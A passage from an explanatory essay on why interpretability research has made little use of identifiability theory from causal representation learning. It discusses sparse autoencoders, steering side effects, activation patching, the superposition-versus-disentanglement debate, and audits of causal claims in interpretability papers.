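This is weak evidence that the method found the causes of the stories. The expected graph contains every possible connection, so a method that never deleted a connection would only have to put the three variables in the right order, which a random guess would do one time in six. The true variables are also unknown. Chen and colleagues asked language models for keywords describing each part of a story, and used the keywords to decide which learned variable was which. In their model, the entire hidden state is a linear function of three variables, although stories differ in many more ways. They describe the case study as a proof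 of concept.

### Known concepts and side effects of steering

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science). They could control how often particular values occurred together, for example positive sentiment and science. They trained SAEs and probes on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma 2.

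The researchers first measured how well the best-matching feature correlated with each concept. Probes did best until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. Among the unsupervised methods, sparse shift autoencoders were at or near the top, and TopK autoencoders also did well. The researchers report that the score for sparse shift autoencoders held up even at a correlation of 1, "as its theory predicts". However, the theory does not predict this for concepts that always change together, and the researchers say that no method can separate completely correlated concepts without further assumptions. The score may have held up because they tied only one value of sentiment to one domain, so the two concepts could still vary separately in other sentences.

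More detailed scores suggested that most features responded to only one concept and that simple classifiers could recover every concept. The main weakness was that each concept was spread over many features, and a classifier needed about ten of them to reach its best accuracy. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected that changing a feature would have little effect on other concepts, but might also have too little effect on its own.

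They tested this by setting the best feature for each concept to five times its maximum activation. Probes on the model's final layer then measured the change in every concept. Selectivity is the effect on the intended concept divided by the sum of the effects on all the others:

| Autoencoder | Pythia, correlation 0.1 | Pythia, correlation 0.9 | Gemma, correlation 0.1 | Gemma, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
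| Standard (ReLU) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

A selectivity of 0.5 means the side effects add up to twice the intended effect. The sum covers several values of three other concepts, so each side effect may be much smaller than the intended one. Even so, steering was far less selective than one would expect from the correlation scores. TopK had higher average selectivity than the sparse shift autoencoder in all four settings, but the sparse shift autoencoder's best feature was more selective than TopK's best in two of them.

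Features can correlate perfectly with concepts and still cause side effects when used for steering. Suppose an activation is t·g₁ + s·g₂, where t is the tense and s is the sentiment. A dictionary with the atoms g₁ + 0.5g₂, g₂ and −0.5g₂ reconstructs it exactly with the coefficients t, s and t, so each coefficient tracks one concept perfectly. But if we raise only the first coefficient by 1, the third term no longer fully cancels the g₂ component of the first, and the sentiment rises by 0.5. Correlations are measured while all the coefficients vary as they normally do, so they don't show what happens when steering changes one coefficient and holds the rest fixed.

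A sparsity penalty discourages such a wasteful dictionary, so the example doesn't show what happened in the trained models. But it does fit another result from Mueller and colleagues, who found that the effect of steering two features at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. The side effects must therefore come from each feature by itself rather than from interactions between features.

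Another possible reason is that later layers use different directions from those that best detect a concept in the input. The researchers cite earlier work that found little overlap between the features that detect a concept and the features that control it in the output. An identifiability theorem about the causes of the text would not rule this out, because it does not cover how the rest of the network uses an activation.

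### Comparison with simpler methods

*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to *I Predict Therefore I Am*, tries to justify a different objective for feature learning. The earlier paper's theorem related a language model's embedding to the log-probability of every combination of concept values. Under similar assumptions, the follow-up derives an approximation that uses the log-probabilities of each concept's values separately. For 20 yes-or-no concepts, this reduces the number of log-probabilities from 1,048,576 to 40.

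If the embedding is a mixture of log-probabilities, an ordinary sparsity penalty has the wrong effect. A log-probability of zero means that a concept is certain, so pushing coefficients towards zero would make every concept active. Liu and colleagues therefore use a linear encoder with normalisation and apply the penalty after a function that behaves roughly like an exponential, which turns log-probabilities back into something like probabilities. They prove that the embedding is such a mixture, but not that there is only one way to undo it. They rely on the theory of sparse dictionaries for uniqueness and acknowledge that several sparse solutions may fit equally well in practice.

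On Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, the best version of the method had an average correlation of about 0.70 to 0.80 with supervised estimates of 27 concepts, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs. The supervised estimates come from linear probes, so the score measures agreement with those probes rather than with true probabilities. The researchers also used this score on Pythia-70M to choose the method's settings. In a more independent test, they trained classifiers on a few examples from each of 113 datasets. The method's features often did better than SAE features, but the differences were not statistically significant. On eight datasets that tested changed conditions, such as altered names or translated text, the method did better in nearly every case.

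Outperforming an SAE is a fairly low standard when labels are available. Mueller and colleagues say earlier benchmarks suggest that SAEs generally do worse than probes and difference-of-means directions, and they recommend supervised methods when the concepts are already known. The sparse shift autoencoder had lower correlations than probes on all four real datasets. In the word lists where only language or only gender changed, averaging the differences would also have given a steering direction without an autoencoder.

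The argument for theory-based methods is stronger when labels are unavailable and concepts are correlated. The clearest evidence is the word list with two correlated concepts, where the sparse shift autoencoder scored 0.90 and the best ordinary SAE scored 0.58. But only one concept changed in each pair of words, which is the easiest situation the theorem covers.

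## Why has interpretability used so little of this theory?

Interpretability researchers adopted activation patching and sparse autoencoders before the methods in the previous section existed. Patching draws on the theory of causal mediation analysis and sparse autoencoders on that of sparse coding, but researchers could use both tools without asking whether other variables would fit equally well. Some knew the literature on disentanglement and explained why they thought their problem was different. Others have attributed the limited use of identifiability theory to separate research communities, assumptions that nobody can check, or poor results, and some doubt that guarantees are worth the effort.

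### Activation patching and causal mediation

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, by Joshi and colleagues, credits activation patching to work by Vig and others in 2020 and connects it with Judea Pearl's 2001 analysis of direct and indirect effects. This kind of analysis, called mediation analysis, measures how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. For example, a training course may raise wages partly through what people learn and partly through the certificate they get.

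Suppose a network computes h = 2x and then y = x + 3h. Raising the input x from 0 to 1 raises the output y from 0 to 7. To find the indirect effect, we keep the input at 0 and use activation patching to copy in h = 2 from the run where x = 1. The output is then 6, so 6 of the 7 units pass through h and the remaining unit is the direct effect.

In a study of wages, researchers can seldom change who gets a certificate without changing anything else. They have to estimate the indirect effect from data, which requires assumptions, such as that no hidden cause affects both certificates and wages. Interpretability researchers can overwrite h in a network, which makes the same causal question much easier to answer, so they could set aside most of the theory about when it can be answered from data.

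But mediation analysis starts with a mediator that somebody has already chosen, so it doesn't help us choose between h and some combination of h and its neighbours.

### Sparse features and sparse coding

Sparse coding began as a way to represent data, such as images, using a few elements of a learned dictionary. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained small networks that stored more features than they had dimensions, and suggested sparse coding as a way to recover the features. They trace the idea of superposition in neural networks to Arora and others, who had proposed that the vector for an ambiguous word is a sum of vectors for its separate meanings.

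Elhage and colleagues did use theory. They applied the k log(n/k) formula from an earlier section, which comes from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. If each of n features is active 1% of the time, k is 0.01n and the formula gives about 0.046n dimensions, so there can be at most about 22 times as many features as dimensions, up to a constant factor. This limits how much superposition is possible, but it doesn't show whether the activations determine the feature directions, because the formula applies when those directions are already known.

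Soon afterwards, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge trained a sparse autoencoder on artificial data and found features almost identical to the true ones. Their first attempts on a small language model were inconclusive, possibly because the autoencoders were too small or had not trained long enough. In a later, larger effort at Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using dictionaries of up to 131,072 atoms. Their paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, also lists earlier work that applied sparse coding to word vectors and dictionary learning to a 12-layer transformer.

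Bricken and colleagues tried several established dictionary-learning algorithms before choosing the sparse autoencoder, which they call a weak method. They chose it partly because it could handle very large data sets. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might find features in the activations that the network itself cannot access. Finding the sparsest code exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and a network layer doesn't do it. An autoencoder is structured like a layer, so they expected it to have similar abilities.

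This second reason reflects an important difference in aims. In causal representation learning, a method is good if it recovers the true variables, however powerful it is. Bricken and colleagues wanted a method no more powerful than the network. But the later experiments on random transformers showed that using a weak method does not ensure that the network uses the features the method finds.

### What interpretability researchers wrote about disentanglement

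Elhage and colleagues discussed disentanglement at some length and traced its goal to Bengio and colleagues. They described most later research as training generative models whose coordinates match the main factors in the data, such as rotation and lighting. They thought interpretability differed from this research in two ways.

One difference is that many layers pass each number separately through a nonlinear function, which makes the neurons' axes special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. Many neurons in such layers already respond to a single feature, so the question is why the others don't. Rotating the latent space of a typical generative model changes nothing, so it has no special axes, and disentanglement researchers first have to impose some.

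They also thought that disentanglement research usually assumes a small number of important factors, whereas a language model may need a huge number of rare features, each of little importance. Superposition would be the natural way to store them. Bricken and colleagues similarly write that disentanglement typically looks for as many factors as there are dimensions, while superposition implies more factors than dimensions. They argue that forcing a network to give each feature its own dimension would usually hurt its performance, because it would have to discard features.

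Bricken and colleagues at first hoped to train networks whose neurons each had one meaning. They explain their failure with a small example. Suppose four features, A to D, are equally common, only one occurs at a time, and each determines the next token. The network has a single neuron that is either on or off.

- If the neuron is on only for A, the network predicts correctly in that case and has to guess among three tokens otherwise. Its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
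- If the neuron is on for A and B, the network always has to guess between two tokens. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, even though the network has no superposition. After experiments with the same outcome, Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not produce language models whose neurons each have a single meaning, and turned to analysing trained networks.

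Neither paper dismissed disentanglement. Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might be a major reason why disentanglement is hard, and that ideas from that literature might help to build networks with less superposition. They also admitted that readers had pointed out some related work that they did not understand well enough to review in detail. So lack of awareness does not explain why these researchers made little use of disentanglement research.

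### How different are the two problems?

Most theorems in causal representation learning rule out superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. That explains why researchers set aside the theorems on nonlinear mixing. But Hillar and Sommer's 2011 uniqueness theorem for sparse data allows superposition, so superposition doesn't explain why researchers paid so little attention to uniqueness.

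The argument about special axes is weaker because it applies only to neurons. Elhage and colleagues point out that word embeddings have no special axes, for the same reason as the linear mixtures in earlier sections. Researchers generally think the residual stream has no special axes either, and they often train sparse autoencoders on it. They then have to choose axes for a representation that doesn't come with any, which is the problem Elhage and colleagues associated with disentanglement.

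A more basic difference is that interpretability researchers haven't agreed on what they are trying to identify, which makes it hard to state a theorem about recovering it. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature and advised against committing to one too early. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models really consist of features or features are just a convenient description.

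Interpretability researchers can still test whether they would find the same features again, as Bricken and colleagues did. They trained a second transformer from a different random start, trained an autoencoder on it, and compared how strongly the two sets of features responded to the same text. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took this as a sign that features have some existence beyond individual models. But the two autoencoders could also agree because they make the same mistake.

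The comparison also depended on what counted as the same feature. The activations of one pair of features had a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the output were negatively correlated. Both features responded to an abbreviation for a scientific journal and correctly raised the probability of the full stop that follows it. The negative correlation came from their effects on tokens that were implausible there anyway. Bricken and colleagues decided that such differences don't matter much, which amounts to choosing an equivalence class, though they didn't describe it that way.

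### One problem under two names?

In 2023, some AI safety researchers made the harsher charge that their own community had been working on a known problem under new names. Interpretability researchers used the terms polysemanticity and superposition for what machine learning researchers had long called entanglement. The critics argued that the new vocabulary had kept the two groups apart and led to redundant work. Influential papers from 2017 and 2020 on neurons with several meanings had barely discussed the earlier literature. One proposed remedy, which makes the neurons in a layer compete, resembled old techniques. The critics also reported that experienced researchers often told newcomers to start projects rather than spend much time reading.

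Others replied that groups often study the same idea under different names, and that each may notice things the others miss. To show that effort had been wasted, they said, the critics would need to find an earlier disentanglement paper that made the same points with similar experiments, not just one that shared the general idea. This is a reasonable demand, and the earlier literature would not fully meet it, because most of it did not study networks with more features than dimensions. The critics had a better case on methods, since disentanglement researchers had developed many ways to train more interpretable representations, and few people in AI safety had tried them.

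We can infer little from a missing citation, as two exchanges in this debate show. One concerned causal scrubbing, a method that tests an explanation of a network by swapping activations that the explanation treats as interchangeable. A reader pointed out that Geiger, Icard and Potts had worked on a closely related theory, causal abstraction, which the original post on causal scrubbing did not mention. One of the method's developers replied that they had known this work well, thought it was different in important ways, and had apparently forgotten to cite it.

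The other exchange concerned causal representation learning itself. Some alignment researchers were developing finite factored sets, an alternative to Pearl's causal graphs. A critic complained that they never mentioned the work of Schölkopf and colleagues, who had also asked how to study causality before anyone has chosen the variables. A defender replied that Schölkopf and colleagues had posed the problem without solving it. That was a fair description of their 2021 paper, but by the time of the exchange, Squires and colleagues and Ahuja and colleagues had proved that special cases could be solved using interventions.

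The defender may have thought those theorems too narrow, or may not have known about them. The same uncertainty applies to any paper that doesn't cite the theory. Its authors may have been unaware of it, judged it irrelevant, found its assumptions impossible to check, or left it out by accident. Counting citations between the two fields would measure how separate they are, but finding out why would require asking the researchers.

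### What the theory could offer, and when

The order of events provides better evidence about some of the explanations:

| Year | Tools in interpretability | Results on identifiability |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | | Locatello and colleagues prove that disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions |
| 2020 | Vig and others use patching to study mediation in a language model | Pairs with few changes determine latent variables; equal predictions determine the last layer up to a linear map |
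| 2022 | Elhage and colleagues propose dictionary learning for superposition | Squires and colleagues and Ahuja and colleagues prove theorems on interventions |
| 2023 | Bricken and colleagues train sparse autoencoders on a transformer | Theorems extend to nonlinear mixing and unknown targets |
| 2024 | | Rajendran and colleagues apply their framework to LLaMA |
| 2025 | | Sparse shift autoencoders; a uniqueness argument for TopK autoencoders |

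When interpretability researchers chose their main tools, the best-known result on disentanglement was an impossibility theorem. The positive results required labels, paired examples or interventions on latent variables, and researchers had mostly tested them on simulated data or simple images. None included a method for finding thousands of features in a language model.

The need to train on large datasets made the choice of method easier. Bricken and colleagues report that training on more data made features sharper and easier to interpret, so they wanted a method that could handle billions of activations. Two nonlinear methods that Song, Sun and colleagues tested in 2025 could not have handled even the 512 neurons in Bricken and colleagues' small transformer.

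Disappointing results came too late to explain these early decisions. Gamella and colleagues published their light tunnel test in 2025, and most comparisons on language models are just as recent. Such results could explain why researchers have been slow to change their methods since. But sparse autoencoders have also disappointed, including by performing worse than simple probes when labels are available, so poor performance alone doesn't explain why researchers have preferred these autoencoders.

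The difficulty of checking assumptions probably limited the theory's use throughout. Elhage and colleagues complained that nobody has a ground truth for the features in real models, and suggested that even a poorly performing network without superposition would be valuable as one. A researcher who relies on an identifiability theorem doesn't need to know the true features, but still has to judge whether the theorem's assumptions hold, for example whether sentiment and topic vary separately in the data. This is often easier than finding the true features, though not always.

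### The wording of 186 claims

Researchers may also neglect identifiability because nobody expects them to address it. Two audits examined whether interpretability papers make causal claims beyond their evidence and whether they state the assumptions behind those claims.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues classified 186 claims from 50 papers using Pearl's ladder of causation, which has three rungs. Association concerns what occurs together, for example whether certain activations predict that a model will refuse a request. Intervention concerns what happens when we change something, for example whether changing those activations affects how often the model refuses. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened in a particular case, for example whether the model would have refused a given prompt if its activations had been different.

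They placed each method on one rung and the wording of each claim on another:

| Rung | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Linear probes, records of when a feature is active | "correlates with", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Intervention | Activation patching, ablation (removing a component), steering | "causally affects", "mediates" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Causal scrubbing, tests of necessity, proofs of uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "computes", "the circuit" |

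The gap is the claim's rung minus the method's rung, or zero if the result is negative. If a researcher trains a probe and writes that the model "encodes" a concept, the gap is 2. If a researcher patches some attention heads and claims to have found "the circuit" for a task, the gap is 1.

Of the 185 claims with valid scores, 99 (53.5%) had a gap, which was one rung for 76 claims and two rungs for 23. Abstracts and the rest of the papers had almost the same rate, so a lack of space doesn't explain the strong wording. Papers on circuits had the highest average rate, 64%, and applied papers the lowest, 35%.

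These figures depend on several debatable choices. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the original coding. Seven models, including Opus 4.5, then repeated it with moderate agreement. For the rung of the claims, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found errors in 16%, mostly about where in the paper a claim appeared. The sample wasn't random, and the researchers haven't published the list of papers.

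The coding also ignored hedging, so "may encode" counted the same as "encodes", and a paper that used "the circuit" in its abstract got no credit for mentioning later that other circuits may exist. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can read something. When Joshi and colleagues treated 12 conventionally worded claims as harmless, the share of claims with a gap fell to 47%. They warn readers not to cite their result as evidence that interpretability findings are unreliable.

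The ladder is also an imperfect way to measure how often researchers neglect identifiability. The coding rule treats "the circuit" as a counterfactual claim, but Joshi and colleagues explain elsewhere in the paper that the step from "a circuit" to "the circuit" goes wrong because the evidence doesn't rule out other circuits, not because the claim changes rung. A researcher could choose every verb correctly and still have found only one of many equally good circuits, like those that Méloux and colleagues counted. The audit shows that loose causal language is common, but not how often the features or circuits are not unique.

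### Assumptions left unstated

The other audit, Lin and Liu's *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026), proposes a rule borrowed from economics. Economists who claim that one thing causes another are expected to name the assumptions that justify the claim. Lin and Liu want interpretability researchers to do the same, to test at least one of their assumptions, and to explain how their conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

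One typical assumption in activation patching is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. The misleading direction in Makelov and colleagues' small network worked by activating such a pathway. Typical assumptions for sparse autoencoders include that the dictionary matches the model's own features and that those features can't be split further.

Lin and Liu reviewed 10 well-known papers and found that none had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some of these assumptions and four stated none. In five papers, the researchers used a measure of success, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, to support a causal claim without saying what would make that inference valid, and in three others they did so partly. The remaining two clearly separated success from identification, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

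Lin and Liu chose the 10 papers deliberately rather than at random, and one person coded them all. Two people then coded 30 papers, and Lin and Liu report that none of these had a dedicated section either. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could not have found such a section in the main text. The two coders often disagreed about whether a paper disclosed any assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu say this strengthens their case, since clear statements would have been easy to code, but it could equally mean that the coding rule was vague or that abstracts contain too little information. They also describe Bricken and colleagues' model as GPT-2, when it was a one-layer transformer, which raises some doubt about how carefully they read the papers.

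Lin and Liu's best evidence comes from cases in which later work tested an unstated assumption. In 2025, for example, Leask and others trained sparse autoencoders with dictionaries of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. About a third of the larger dictionary's features were missing from the smaller one, and others were combinations of the smaller one's features. A researcher who had written down the assumption that features are indivisible could have tested it earlier. But Lin and Liu go too far in suggesting that without a canonical dictionary, the features are arbitrary up to rotation. The sparsity penalty still rules out most rotations, even if it allows several dictionaries.

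The audit of full papers suggests that interpretability authors seldom have to defend an assumption about identification to publish. This would help explain why researchers who know the theory don't use it. But the field's neglect of the theory could just as easily have produced this convention, and neither audit involved asking authors for their reasons.

### Is success on proxy tasks enough?

Some researchers think that interpretability can do without identifiability guarantees. Joshi and colleagues list results that support this view, none of which required proof that the extracted concepts or directions were unique. Chess grandmasters have improved by studying concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program, steering vectors have made models refuse requests, and probes have predicted sentiment and truthfulness accurately.

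According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and others made this a general principle in 2025. In their pragmatic approach, researchers choose measurable proxy tasks on which success would bring them closer to a goal such as safer models. They judge a method by its performance on these tasks rather than by how well it reconstructs activations or how readable its features are. This avoids a problem that Locatello and colleagues found in disentanglement, where researchers could not tell which models were good from the measures available without labels.

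Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to other situations. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when somebody rephrases the question, and probes that fail on new kinds of data. They argue that a proxy can support a broader conclusion only if no other internal explanation would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal, which is a requirement of identifiability.

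Suppose all honest answers in our proxy data are long and all dishonest ones are short. A probe that detects honesty and a probe that detects length both score 100%, so we can't tell from this data which probe we have. On new data where length is unrelated to honesty, and half the answers are honest, the length probe scores about 50%. We can use identifiability theory to work out in advance that we also need answers in which honesty and length vary separately.

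A pragmatic researcher could reach the same conclusion by testing the probe on a second proxy task. Both sides would then collect much the same data, but they would still disagree about whether theory helps to find the right test sooner. Joshi and colleagues say theory can help predict which changes in the data will cause failures, but they acknowledge that testing such predictions in advance is future work.

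Their argument also does not require recovering individual variables. A proxy only has to rule out explanations that would lead to different results on the real task. If two sets of coordinates give the same classifications on every input, it makes no difference which of them we use. Joshi and colleagues allow for this with the minimum equivalence classes mentioned in the first section:

| Task | Minimum class proposed by Joshi and colleagues | Reason |
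|---|---|---|
| Sorting inputs into two categories | Affine | An affine map turns a flat boundary into another flat boundary |
| Steering | Blockwise | We can change the part of the representation for one concept without changing the others |
| Editing one item of knowledge | Individual coordinates | We have to change one element and leave the rest alone |

These are proposals rather than theorems, but they help explain why many researchers manage without the theory. If we have labels, we can train a probe for the first task without identifying anything else. For steering, we can often average the differences in activations between pairs of prompts, provided the differences unrelated to the target concept cancel out. The theory is most useful when we don't know in advance which concepts to look for.

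Elhage and colleagues originally wanted to solve superposition so that researchers could list all of a model's features and then claim, for example, that no feature related to deception takes part in certain circuits. A dictionary of features that isn't unique can't support such a claim, because a feature missing from one dictionary may appear in another, as Paulo and Belrose found when they retrained their autoencoders.

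Some researchers no longer expect sparse autoencoders to find the true directions a model uses, and regard them as one unsupervised technique among others, like clustering. Uniqueness matters much less to someone who uses a dictionary only to come up with hypotheses and then tests each one separately.

### Growing contact between the fields

Several researchers now work on both causal representation learning and interpretability. Locatello, the lead author of the impossibility theorem for disentanglement, also co-wrote *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*. Buchholz and Rajendran proved a theorem on unknown interventions before adapting the approach to chosen concepts in language models. Lachapelle, who developed much of the theory of mechanism sparsity, helped create sparse shift autoencoders.

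Joshi and colleagues come from both interpretability and causal representation learning. Mueller had worked on circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, while Brendel and Reizinger work at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, where Schölkopf is a director. The group thanks a 2025 workshop on causality for bringing collaborators together, and Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety research, gave Mueller a grant for the work. Joshi and colleagues also report that Miller and others reduced interference between features during interventions by adding a training penalty. The penalty was inspired by the principle of independent causal mechanisms, a founding idea of causal representation learning.

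Interpretability researchers also have contact with causality researchers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) brought together researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apollo Research with Geiger, one of the developers of causal abstraction. The two fields also share at least one venue, the Conference on Causal Learning and Reasoning, which published work on mechanism sparsity in 2022 and on distributed alignment search in 2024.

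Interpretability methods published at the same venues as identifiability research are not necessarily identifiable. Geiger and others used causal theory to design distributed alignment search, but Makelov and colleagues later showed that the method can find misleading directions. Most of these examples also come from researchers who already worked on identifiability and then turned to language models. It would be stronger evidence of influence if interpretability teams began choosing their training data or dictionary sizes to satisfy a theorem's conditions.
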